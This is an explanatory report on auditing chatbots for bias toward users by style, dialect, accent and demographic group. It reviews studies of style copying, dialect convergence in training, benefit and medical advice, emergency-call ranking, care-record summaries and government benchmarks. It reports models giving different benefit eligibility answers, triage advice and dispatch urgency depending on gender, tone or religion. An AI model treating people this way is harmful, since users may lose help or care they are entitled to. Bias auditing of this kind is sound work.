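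For length, readability and the other measures of complexity, R² was at most 0.34. For formality in emails, the paper's text gives 3.7%, but an appendix table gives 8.1%. The second figure appears to be correct, because R² in a regression with a single predictor is the square of the standardised coefficient, which the paper gives as 0.285, and 0.285² is 0.081. The researchers conclude that simple copying cannot account for the differences.

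A low R² does not justify that conclusion. R² measures how much of all the variation between replies comes from copying, including variation between an email about homework and one about a business deal. The audit should measure how much of the average gap between the two styles comes from copying, which can be a very different share.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model copies one fifth of any difference in formality and does nothing else that depends on the user's style. The two sets of email requests in the study differed by 15 points of formality, so the average gap in the replies would be:

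0.2 × 15 = 3 points

Copying would explain the entire gap, which is also about the size of the gap that the researchers found. Now suppose that formality has a standard deviation of 8 points among requests in the same style, and that topic and chance add a standard deviation of 7 points to the replies. With two equally large groups, half of the 15-point difference lies on each side of the overall average, so:

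variance from copying = 0.2² × (7.5² + 8²) ≈ 4.8

R² = 4.8 / (4.8 + 7²) ≈ 0.09

R² can be only 9% even when copying explains the whole gap, so the study's 8.1% is compatible with copying fully explaining the difference in formality, but does not prove it.

Copying does not explain some of the other results. For emails and job applications, longer requests tended to get shorter replies, the opposite of what copying would produce. The requests also differed greatly in politeness, but this had no clear effect on the average politeness of the replies.

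To test whether a model copies the user's formality, an auditor could vary formality separately from other features, such as hedging. One request might be hedged and formal ("I should be grateful if you could perhaps draft a letter") and another direct and casual ("write me a letter to my boss"). If replies match the formality of the request with or without hedges, the model is probably copying it. If hedges make replies less formal even when the request is very formal, copying doesn't explain the change.

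A chatbot that copies the user's style can still do harm, since an employer may reject a casual covering letter. If copying is the cause, a deployer could tell the model to ignore the style of the request and write for whoever will read the document.

### Whether particular words carried over

The researchers also considered whether the model was copying particular words, such as "maybe" and "we" from a user's "maybe we could", and whether those words made its replies simpler. Some such words did carry over. Replies to "women's" email requests contained 1.5 hedges on average, compared with 1.0 for the "men's" versions. In job applications, collective words averaged 1.2 for the "women's" versions and 0.6 for the "men's".

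To estimate how much this mattered, Van Koevering and Field used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

In the indirect effect, the style of the request changes how many of the repeated words (hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives) appear in the reply, and these words change the reply's complexity. The direct effect is the rest of the style's effect on complexity. The team estimated the uncertainty from 2,000 random resamples of the data and reports only partial mediation, for a few measures.

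The paper does not report the size of the indirect effects, so readers cannot tell how large the "partial" effect is. It does report R² values for how well the four word counts predict complexity, and the highest is 0.34, for email length. Even that figure is hard to interpret because the team used raw counts. Longer emails have more room for hedges, so length may be increasing the number of hedges rather than the reverse.

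The mediation analysis also left out formality. A rough calculation suggests that the repeated collective words explain little of the 1.8-point formality gap. Replacing one noun with "we" in a job application of about 285 words lowers its formality score by roughly 0.35 points, so an extra 0.6 collective words would lower it by about 0.2 points.

### When a new style changes the request

Some of the rewrites changed the request itself, which is a more basic problem. One pair in the paper is "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" and "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team". The first is a request for a finished email, while the second can be read as an invitation to write it together.

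The reply to the first began with the subject line of the email. The reply to the second began "I'd be happy to help you compose an email", suggested starting with a basic structure, and then gave a draft. That is a sensible response to someone who wants to write together, but it also affects the score. The opening scores about 47 for formality when counted by hand. If it came before a 180-word email that scored 63, the whole reply would score about 60.6. That 2.4-point drop is most of the average gap for emails, even though the email itself would be unchanged.

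It isn't clear how many replies had such openings, so this calculation shows only how large the problem could be. An auditor can avoid it by scoring only the document. Users who do want to collaborate should also get a different kind of help, and an audit that counts this as bias would penalise a model for responding to what they want.

Other rewrites changed the task in different ways. A student had asked ChatGPT to "help me write an email" to a professor about a grade. In the "women's" version, the student asks, "Could you perhaps guide me on how to write an email", which calls for advice more than a draft. In the "men's" version, the student mentions needing to email the professor but never asks for anything.

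Another rewrite added an explicit sign of gender. The instructions for the "women's" style told GPT-4 to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her". When it rewrote a request for a sailing instructor's covering letter, which had not mentioned the instructor's sex, it added a line about "bringing out her passion for the water". A model that responded differently to the rewritten request might be reacting to the applicant being a woman rather than to the user's style.

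Raters found that nearly all the rewrites had kept their meaning, but they were comparing each one with its original, and even a score of "somewhat similar" counted as a success. A stricter check would show raters the two rewrites together and ask whether the same document would satisfy both users. The auditor could then repeat the analysis using only the pairs that pass.

The study gives good evidence that some older models write plainer documents when the request contains many of these features, but it does not show how often women receive such documents. Hedges appeared in only about 5% of the full-sentence WildChat text the researchers examined, and tag questions in under 1%, while the rewrites were full of both. Requests written by real women and men would show smaller, more realistic differences in style, and the replies would probably differ less too.

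### How training makes replies standard

Copying is much less evident when users write in a dialect. In an October 2026 study, Kou and colleagues traced how this comes about during training. Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. A base model first learns to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it from examples of good replies, and preference training uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to checkable tasks. The team chose ten open model lineages, families of models whose developers publish a version after each stage.

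The researchers prepared 287 requests in standard English and several other varieties, and measured how far the replies moved toward each user's variety. They began with density, the share of the places where a dialect feature could appear in which it does appear. For example, a text with ten verbs that could drop their final "-s", one of which does, has a density of 0.1 for that feature. The convergence ratio then compares replies with requests:

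convergence ratio = (density in replies to dialect − density in replies to standard English) / (density in dialect requests − density in standard requests)

A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ from each other as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the user's variety makes no difference. For example, if dialect features fill 50% of the possible places in the dialect requests and 2% in the replies to them, but none in the standard requests or their replies, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.5, or 0.04. The team did not count words inside quotations or in any run of four words that also appeared in the request, so a model could not raise its ratio by repeating the question. Spelling and some other features had too few possible places, so for these the team used the number of features per 100 words instead.

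OLMo 2 7B is typical of the models. Its ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training. For AAE, the ratio was only 0.022 even in the base model, which was simply continuing the user's text, and it was close to zero after fine-tuning. Formal requests were an exception and got more formal replies at every stage.

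The models could still write in dialect. When the team asked OLMo 2 7B to reply in AAE, it used the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% in its ordinary replies. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) also found that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favoured standard American English continuations, even when the preceding text was in AAE.

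Five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rarely followed African American English, with ratios of at most 0.009. They followed British spelling more often (0.089 to 0.207) and, in some cases, Nigerian Pidgin even more often (0.116 to 0.502). A deployer therefore can't assume that a chatbot that ignores one dialect will ignore all of them.

### How uniform replies can hide unequal training

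A chatbot's training may have treated dialects differently even if the chatbot answers everyone in standard English. Suppose a model initially has a 1% chance of matching a user's British spelling and the same chance of matching a user's AAE. Training raises the first to 2% and lowers the second to 0.5%. The model is now four times as likely to match British spelling as AAE, but a small audit would miss the difference because at least 98% of replies to either group are still standard. The difference might become visible later if a deployer told the chatbot to match its users' style.

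Kou and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing each model before and after a training stage. For every request they took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and calculated how much the training had changed the probability of each:

change = (log probability after training − log probability before) / length of reply

They then took the change for the matching reply minus the change for the standard one, and subtracted the same difference for a user who had written in standard English. The second subtraction removes any general shift for or against dialect. A positive result, which they call a matching bonus, means that training specifically favoured matching that kind of user.

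Preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten lineages, after the team adjusted for reply length and for how likely each reply had been beforehand. The average difference was 0.020 per token on the logarithmic scale, which adds up to 2 over a 100-token reply, or a factor of about seven in relative probability (e² ≈ 7.4).

The finding depends partly on how the team analysed the data. Without the adjustment, one lineage, OLMo 2 32B, showed the opposite pattern. The team also chose this comparison after registering its plan. The registered analysis found an effect in the same direction in nine of the ten lineages, but the effect was statistically clear in only two.

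The varieties being compared also differ in both social prestige and the type of feature matched. Writing "colour" for "color" changes a letter, while matching AAE means changing grammar, which training may discourage for reasons unrelated to who speaks it. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing British spelling with Singlish particles such as "lah", since neither involves grammar. Training pushed the two in opposite directions in seven of the ten lineages. This suggests that grammar is not the only factor, but it does not establish that prestige is the cause.

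A lack of dialect in the preference data may be part of the explanation. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in two of the preference datasets triggered the team's dialect detectors. The team added examples to train a small model, OLMo 2 1B, to match its users' dialect. These had no clear effect until they made up a third of the data, and then the model also used dialect in replies to standard English. A more balanced set of examples, which also penalised overdoing a dialect and imposing it on other users, largely removed that side effect. But the model still used some dialect when users explicitly asked for standard English, and the method failed three of the five criteria that the team had set in advance.

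Few deployers could run this kind of test because it requires versions of the model from before and after each training stage, which providers of commercial chatbots rarely release. A city could ask its provider for the results, but it would still need to test the chatbot's replies.

### Convergence in ordinary conversations

Two studies of conversation seem to contradict the finding that chatbots ignore their users' style. In 2025, Blevins and colleagues had sixteen versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 take over one side of existing dialogues from everyday English practice, film scripts and radio interviews, and compared each model's line with the original human line. In 79% of comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the person had, and in 62.5% they matched the length of the previous line more closely. Models trained to follow instructions generally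 matched the other speaker less than base models did, which fits Kou and colleagues' results.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from WildChat, in eight languages. The measure asks how much likelier a reply is to contain a feature when the previous message contained it:

convergence = P(feature in reply, given feature in message) − P(feature in reply)

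ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages. For English function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations, ChatGPT scored 0.068 on average and its users scored 0.035. For common nouns, the scores were 0.442 and 0.141. People talking to other people scored about the same as ChatGPT's users, so the chatbot's behavior was unusual.

These results are compatible with the near absence of dialect in chatbot replies because the studies counted different things. A reply about late rent has to mention "rent", and this measure counts that as convergence even though the word is unrelated to the user's background. Kou and colleagues excluded copied phrases and counted only features that distinguish one variety from another. A chatbot can therefore repeat a tenant's nouns and negations without copying the tenant's grammar. Message length may also inflate the convergence scores,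 since long messages contain more kinds of words and may get longer replies.

Blevins found no consistent tendency for convergence to grow or shrink during a conversation. Testing with single messages may therefore not miss much, at least for this kind of copying. But neither study grouped users by demographics, so neither shows whether a chatbot adapts to some groups more than others.

### Accents in spoken requests

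The main difficulty of dialect experiments is that an auditor can't change the dialect of a written request without changing its words. Speech avoids this problem because two people can read the same request aloud in different accents. If a voice assistant responds to them differently, the wording can't be the reason, although the speakers' voices or the quality of the recordings might be.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared how three speech models responded to six accents. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful replies to speakers with a Southern British accent and its least helpful to speakers with an Eastern European accent, a gap of 0.59 points on the judge's scale. Qwen3-Omni's largest gap was only 0.14 points. Courtesy hardly varied, and when an LLM judge compared pairs of replies for respectfulness, 88% of the comparisons were ties.

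The judge also picked the best and worst replies in each of 238 groups. It chose the reply to the Eastern European accent as the worst 52 times, compared with about 40 expected if the replies to all six accents were equally good. No accent differed significantly from mainstream American English in this test. An audit that checked only for politeness would have passed these models and missed the difference in LFM2-Audio's helpfulness.

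*VIBE* (2026) repeated its accent experiment with a second collection of recordings to test whether the results held for different sentences and for speakers with different first languages. The models kept roughly the same order from most to least biased (a rank correlation of 0.76), and the bias was again greatest when they gave advice. The second collection had only 24 speakers, so a few distinctive voices could have influenced the scores for individual accents.

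## Experiments in which the advice or decision changes, including public services

A demographic cue that changes a chatbot's answer can do more harm than one that changes only its tone. If the city's chatbot tells one tenant to apply for an emergency payment and tells another in the same position that no help exists, the second tenant may lose money and never find out why. Researchers have looked for such differences in answers about benefits, medical advice, rankings of emergency calls, and summaries of care records. In some experiments the cue describes someone other than the user, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a chatbot treats its users.

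### Benefit questions after a real conversation

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead of invented cues. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 chatbots from PRISM, a public collection that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They then tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B on 534 new questions about medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, placing each conversation before each question as if the same person had gone on to ask it.

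The 100 benefit questions cover 50 US government benefits. Each benefit has one scenario in which the person qualifies and one in which they do not. The team took the eligibility rules from the US government's website, had ChatGPT draft the scenarios and checked them. In one, a member of an American Indian tribe with limited income asks about financial assistance. In another, a citizen under 65 asks whether anything might disqualify them from Medicare, so "Yes" does not always mean "eligible". The models could answer only "Yes" or "No". The team recorded the probability of each word, which can reveal shifts too small to change the answer.

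Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible, although none of the rules depended on gender. The gaps look small, at roughly 0.05 or less on the team's chart, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of an answer). A shift of 0.05 would lower a 50% chance of hearing "eligible" to 48.8%, and a 95% chance to 94.8%. If a chatbot always gave the more likely answer, a shift this small would change that answer only when the two options were almost equally likely.

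The analysis also measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Half the scenarios describe someone who does not qualify, so answering "eligible" less often prevents some errors and causes others. Eligible women become more likely to miss out on a payment, though fewer ineligible women waste time applying. Wrongly turning a claimant away usually does more harm than wrongly encouraging her to apply, so an auditor of a benefits service should report the two error rates separately for each group.

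The results in the other domains do not add up to a simple ranking of favoured and disfavoured groups.

| Domain | Main differences |
|---|---|
| Medical advice | Both models tended to send non-White users to a doctor more often than White users, except those of mixed ethnicity. They sent older users less often than young ones. |
| Legal rights | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men. Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than White users, and users of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones. |
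| Political facts | Both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary users and Hispanic users, and more conservative answers to Black users and older users. |
| Starting salary | Both models suggested less for non-White users than for White users. The largest gap was just over $400 a year. |

On an $80,000 salary, $400 is half a percent. The medical result for older users is more worrying, because a doctor had checked that the right answer was the same for every user.

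Kearney and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model treated two groups differently at p < 0.05. In some domains, more than half the questions showed such a difference between women and men or between Black and White users. Chance alone would produce about 5%. But each question was tested in thousands of conversations, so even a tiny shift in probability can be statistically significant. A significant difference therefore rarely means that the model told one group "Yes" and the other "No".

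This design makes the cues realistic but does not isolate them. The conversations differ in topic as well as style, partly because PRISM's organisers asked people in some sessions to discuss their values or something controversial. Some users may also have stated their identity outright. If women in the collection talked about different things from men, those topics could have influenced the later answers. The same conversations precede all 100 benefit questions, so a chance difference in topic would recur in each one and look like a consistent pattern. The vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa, so their results may not apply well to Black Americans, who are far more likely to ask about American benefits.

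### Patient messages and medical advice

Rewriting a single message gives an auditor more control. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to change how patients came across in medical cases drawn from an online forum, cancer summaries and medical examinations. It swapped the patient's gender, removed signs of gender, made the message more colourful, or made it more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians then made three yes-or-no decisions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral.

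The reference answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians on the original version. GPT-4o agreed with it on 91.7% of decisions, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the message was more colourful, agreement fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5 32B. Changes of tone reduced agreement more than changes of gender did for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewritten messages often increased these recommendations. Needless appointments waste patients' time and clinics' money, though they are usually less dangerous than missed ones.

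The rewrites may have changed the medical facts. A patient who says they "might have had" chest pain is telling a doctor something different from one who says they had it. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier collection of 800 clinical texts with the same four kinds of change, used a model to add language that made the patient sound less sure, which could easily make it unclear whether the patient had a symptom.

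Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite.

| Who decided | Manage at home | See someone in person | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
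| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians' row is not a fair measure of human steadiness. Dropping every case in which their majority changed its mind keeps their score almost constant. The other rows are still informative, because they show models changing their advice on cases where doctors saw no reason to. (The paper also gives DeepSeek-R1 an overall drop of 14.2 points, but its three figures average 10.9.)

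The gender results show instability but don't establish a bias against women or men. The swaps change some patients from male to female and others from female to male, and the accuracy figures combine both. To find a bias, an auditor would have to compare how often patients are sent home across all the male versions and all the female versions. The tone results suggest that patients who write expressively or hesitantly may get different advice, but a health service would still need to know which of its patients write that way to tell whether this affects some groups more than others.

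### Emergency calls and people the caller describes

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested whether models rank a call as more or less urgent depending on the people in it. They wrote 15 pairs of invented calls, each in English and Mandarin Chinese, and gave every version 30 times to 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2:

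15 pairs × 2 versions × 2 languages × 11 models × 30 runs = 19,800 outputs

The models rated each call from 1 (no police officer needed) to 5 (immediate danger that needs specialists). In most pairs, the cue was about a suspect or another person the caller described, so the study mainly concerns fairness toward people a system judges.

In the table, a positive number means that the cue raised the average urgency across the 11 models.

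| Call | Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag left in a subway station | Islamic dress or a Muslim name | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Man standing near a monument | Islamic dress or a Muslim name | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Caller followed home | Victim is a woman, not a man | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Caller followed home | Follower is a "Black man" | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Drunk man harassing people outside a bar | The man is a "Black man" | +0.12 | +0.06 |

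The two Mandarin results for race could be due to chance. The third row is the closest of these results to first-person fairness because the victim is the caller.

The religious cue raised the urgency of one call and lowered that of another, so the models were not simply treating Muslims as more threatening. A few models account for most of the drop in urgency for the monument call. In Mandarin, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked that call two levels lower when it contained the cue, which could be the difference between sending an officer and taking a report by phone. The researchers did not set a correct ranking. A man standing near a monument has committed no crime, so the lower ranking may be better, but it should not depend on his religion.

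All the models were instructed to rank calls solely by the nature and circumstances of the incident, but the differences still appeared. A city therefore cannot rely on a similar instruction in its own system prompt to prevent them.

#### The comparison with no description

The race pairs compare a suspect described as a "Black man" with one whom the caller does not describe, so the versions differ in whether there is a description at all, as well as in the mention of race. A model might rank a call differently whenever the caller gives a description, perhaps because it makes the suspect easier to find. Guey and colleagues note that the lower urgency in the call about being followed runs against a familiar stereotype, but without a "White man" version they cannot tell whether the word "Black" caused the difference.

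The religious pairs have the same weakness, since one version mentions a turban or a Muslim name and the other has no corresponding detail. A baseball cap or a common Christian name would have made a better comparison. The gender pairs avoid this because both versions state the person's gender, but they cannot show whether a gap comes from a higher result for one gender or a lower result for the other.

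#### Thirty runs of ten texts

The team set the models' temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from their replies. To get some variation, they placed each call between a short opening and closing, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" and "Okay, that is all." There were only ten pairs, so each model received ten distinct texts, three times each. Repeating the same text at temperature zero mostly produces the same label, so the repetitions add little information.

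This matters for the statistics. The researchers calculated that 30 runs per version would reliably detect an effect size of 0.74. With ten independent texts the figure is about 1.3, because it grows with the square root of the loss in sample size:

0.74 × √(30 / 10) ≈ 1.3

Treating the copies as separate evidence also makes the p-values too small. Even the ten texts describe the same incident with different greetings. The study has only five incidents for each type of cue, and the results could be quite different with five others.

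#### Bias in ambiguous calls

The most useful finding for auditors is that the gaps were concentrated in calls that did not involve violence in progress. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 0.015 levels in the six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, and 0.207 in the other nine, which included loitering, an abandoned bag and a past theft. All 34 gaps of half a level or more came from these nine calls.

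The researchers seem to have formed the two groups after seeing which calls showed bias. If so, their very small p-value for the difference between the groups is circular. The instructions also nearly gave the answer for the six violent calls by defining the second-highest level as covering violent events in progress. But "violence in progress" is a clear rule that anyone could apply to new calls before testing them, and there is a simple mathematical reason to expect the same pattern.

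Suppose a cue pushes the log-odds of an answer up by an amount b. The probability p of that answer then changes by roughly:

change ≈ b × p × (1 − p)

If b is 0.5, the probability rises by about 12 percentage points when the model was evenly split, but by less than one point when it was already 98% sure. A cue can therefore have the same influence inside the model in both cases but noticeably change the probability only when the model was unsure, so an audit made up of easy questions could miss it.

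### Summaries of care records

A model can also influence a public service without interacting with the public. Some social workers in Britain use LLMs to summarise long case notes, and a colleague may then read only the summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries for gender bias using the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, in which social workers described what each person needed. Rickman used Llama 3 to write a gender-reversed version of each record, excluding those that would no longer make sense, such as records mentioning a mastectomy.

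Four models summarised both versions at six lengths. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B dated from 2024, and two older models from 2019 served as benchmarks. Llama 3's summaries of men and women did not differ significantly in sentiment, themes or choice of words. Gemma's summaries of men focused more on physical and mental health and described their conditions more directly, while its summaries of women more often played down their needs. Rickman corrected for the large number of words compared, and counted a word as used differently only if two separate tests agreed.

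In an invented example, one summary says, "He cannot wash or dress without help", and the other says, "She manages washing and dressing with support". Both could describe the same person. English councils allocate care according to need, so a manager who read only the summaries might give the man more hours. Rickman raises this risk but did not test whether the wording would change anyone's decision. A follow-up study could give each version to different care managers and compare the hours they award.

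In a needs assessment, a bleak and specific summary may get someone help, so sentiment scores alone could have misled an auditor. Gemma wrote more negatively about men, and an auditor looking for unkind language might have concluded that men were at a disadvantage. Rickman also dropped one of three sentiment tools before the main test because it scored the male and female versions of the original records differently.

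### Evidence that answers often stay the same

Several results, most clearly those from tests of politeness, suggest that changing a user's manner does not always change the answer. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 multiple-choice questions, with a very polite opening, a very rude one or none. One of the rude openings was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

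Accuracy was usually slightly lower with rude openings, but the largest significant gap in any subject was 3.2 percentage points. Only four of the 54 comparisons within subjects were statistically significant, all in philosophy and law. The team did not correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce two or three significant results. Gemini showed no significant effect.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, tested models with 570 questions and seven tones, from flattery to threats, and found that the effect of tone on accuracy depended heavily on the model. Average accuracy varied across the tones by 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.1 for GPT-4o, but by 11.1 for GPT-5 nano and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which are smaller and cheaper models. The worst scores came from extreme tones that few people would use, such as threatening to destroy the model.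 Ordinary polite wording changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points compared with neutral wording.

Insults lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for GPT-5 nano and 3.9 points for Flash Lite. Some people swear at a benefits office when their payments are late, so a city that chose a small model to save money would have reason to test it with angry messages.

An earlier result from Dobariya and Kumar shows how easily a small test can mislead. In 2025 they reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. This suggested that rudeness helped, but the difference was only two answers. When they tested GPT-4o on a 50-question set again in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

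The politeness studies limit what one can conclude from the medical results but do not contradict them. In the politeness studies, a rude or polite sentence came before an exam question with one correct answer, and the question itself stayed the same. Deciding whether a patient needs an appointment involves judgement, and the medical rewrites changed the wording throughout the message. Neither politeness study varied the user's dialect, education or demographic group, so a model that passed both could still respond differently to the second tenant's "aint".

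Some tests of identity and dialect also found little difference. Kearney and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anjali Kantharuban and others, which found that models' recommendations of places to live and universities did not differ significantly between African American English and standard English. In the dispatch study, Llama 4 Maverick's average gap was 0.03 levels, compared with 0.27 for DeepSeek V3.2.

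A good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another, though. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 treated men and women alike in Rickman's care summaries, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was slightly less likely to tell women that they qualified for a benefit. The two tests differ in model size, task and type of cue, and any of these could explain the different results.

### What the public-sector benchmarks leave out

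Two benchmarks for government chatbots published in 2026 cover much of what a public service needs, but neither compares how a chatbot responds to different users who ask the same thing. A city using them would still need to run its own test for that.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, generated 22,066 questions and model answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK. They based the style of the questions on real requests for advice in online forums. Each question belongs to an invented persona with an age group, level of education, income, occupation, region and degree of digital skill. The published scores are not broken down by persona, so they cannot show whether answers differ between demographic groups. Even with a breakdown, lower scores for low-income personas might not indicate bias, because the personas ask different questions and theirs might cover harder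 subjects.

To score a reply, one model breaks it into separate claims and checks how many the expected answer supports. Let S be the number of supported claims, R the number of claims in the reply and K the number of facts in the expected answer. Then:

precision = S / R

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer about late housing benefit contains five facts. A reply that gives four of them and leaves out the right to appeal scores 0.89. A reply that gives all five and adds a reproach about paying rent on time scores 0.91, if the checker counts the reproach as one unsupported claim. The score would be the same if the extra claim were a harmless remark about office hours, because the score measures substance and reflects disrespect only by accident.

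The formula can also fail to detect an omitted option. It counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts, so a reply that stated four facts and repeated one in other words could score a perfect 1. An auditor comparing users would do better to mark each expected fact as present or absent in both users' replies. In the published tests of 11 models, average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 when the models saw no example answers. Their replies contained between 5 and 17 more claims than the official answer, which makes an omission easy to overlook.

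The Dutch benchmark by Samson and colleagues, which the City of Amsterdam uses to compare models, includes tests for social bias. One part asks ambiguous questions about people to see whether a model relies on stereotypes about age or disability. Another simulates hiring decisions and varies the applicant's gender or country of origin. Both test fairness to people the model describes or judges, whereas the city's advisers had asked for consistent treatment of users.

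Its results still warn against relying on a better model to solve the problem, because bias had little relation to price or quality across more than 30 models. The team leaves open whether a low bias score predicts fair behaviour in a real task such as processing benefits.

The Amsterdam benchmark also measures whether a model acknowledges that it lacks the information to answer. In these tests, GPT-5 did so appropriately only 14% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, although GPT-5 did best of all the models on factual questions. This may also matter for bias, because a name or dialect could have more influence on the answer when a chatbot guesses instead of asking for a missing detail, but the benchmark did not test that.

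### Choosing questions that can reveal a difference

For the housing chatbot, these experiments are a reason to include questions that the official guidance does not settle on the facts given. A tenant might ask whether housing benefit will stop because a partner now stays four nights a week. The reply should probably ask about the partner's income and main address. The auditor can check whether the chatbot asks both tenants in a matched pair for those details, or asks one and tells the other that the benefit will end.

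The auditor should pick the ambiguous questions before seeing any results for the demographic groups. Benefits advisers could mark the questions on which they disagree, or the auditor could send neutral versions to the chatbot several times and note where its answers vary. Kearney and colleagues similarly kept the versions of their medical and legal questions about which each model was least certain. The models therefore faced somewhat different questions, which makes it harder to say which model is fairer.

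Clear questions still belong in the test, because most people may be asking them. Suppose one real question in five is ambiguous, and informal writers get five percentage points fewer correct answers on those and no fewer on the rest. Their average loss across all questions is one point. Testing only ambiguous questions would overstate that loss as five points, and testing only clear ones would miss it. Reporting results for the two kinds separately, along with how common each is, avoids both errors.

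Every language the service offers needs its own test. In the dispatch study, the gender gap was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the race gap was about twice as large in English, even though the average gap was almost the same in both (0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin). Majithia and colleagues tested only English, although GOV.UK also publishes in Welsh. Translating the test set would not be enough to test dialect and formality, since "aint" has no exact Welsh equivalent. Native speakers would have to write messages that sound informal to other Welsh speakers.

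The auditor should score substance and tone on the same replies. Tests that allow only "Yes" or "No" are easy to score but cannot show whether a refusal came with an apology, a reproach or a referral to other help. With free-text replies, the auditor can record both how the chatbot addressed each tenant and which facts and options it gave them.

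## Evidence from real conversations and outside testing

Most of the experiments so far used requests researchers wrote or rewrote. A provider can also study the requests its users sent, and outsiders can test the service the public uses. Both approaches bring an audit closer to everyday use, but they give the auditor less control over what differs between users.

### Real requests under different names

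Eloundou and colleagues studied the effect of names by resending the first message from stored ChatGPT conversations to the model under different user names. They put the name where ChatGPT would normally keep it, either in its memory of earlier chats or in the custom instructions that users write about themselves. The two methods gave closely matching results. They used 30 common American names to compare women and men, and 40 women's names and 40 men's names for each group to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users.

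The messages were private, so GPT-4o read them and the researchers saw only task names, general descriptions and percentages. GPT-4o sorted requests into 66 tasks in nine domains, such as "write cover letter" under employment. These tasks covered about a third of all requests. GPT-4o then judged replies from six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers showed people requests from two public collections.

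For each pair of replies, the judge decided whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or neither. At first the team told the judge who had received which reply, and it called almost every difference harmful, even after they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the groups, removed users' names from the replies and ran each comparison in both orders. The score for a request is:

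score = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

For example, in response to the ambiguous request for "ece" projects, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects to a user called Anthony 95% of the time, but to a user called Ashley only about half the time. In random pairs of responses, Ashley would get education and Anthony engineering about 47.5% of the time, and the reverse would happen about 2.5% of the time. If the judge objected to every such pair, the score would be the difference, 45%.

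OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports an overall rate of harmful stereotypes of around 0.1%, rising to around 1% in some domains for older models. Open-ended writing had the highest rates. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. OpenAI has since replaced all six models studied.

The 0.1% average gives each domain equal weight, regardless of how many people use it, so it is not the risk in a typical conversation. OpenAI's summary also gives a figure of "less than 1%", which is a share of only the cases in which the name changed the reply.

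### Small differences in tone

A harmful stereotype is a narrower target than a difference in tone. Eloundou and colleagues looked for tone in two ways, with different results. First, GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's replies to 100,000 random requests from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, one of which was tone and politeness. The ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. Second, it compared pairs of replies within each task and described any consistent differences. Some of those for gender were:

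| Task | Description of the reply | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice | Friendlier | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Career advice | More professional | 47.9% | 52.1% |
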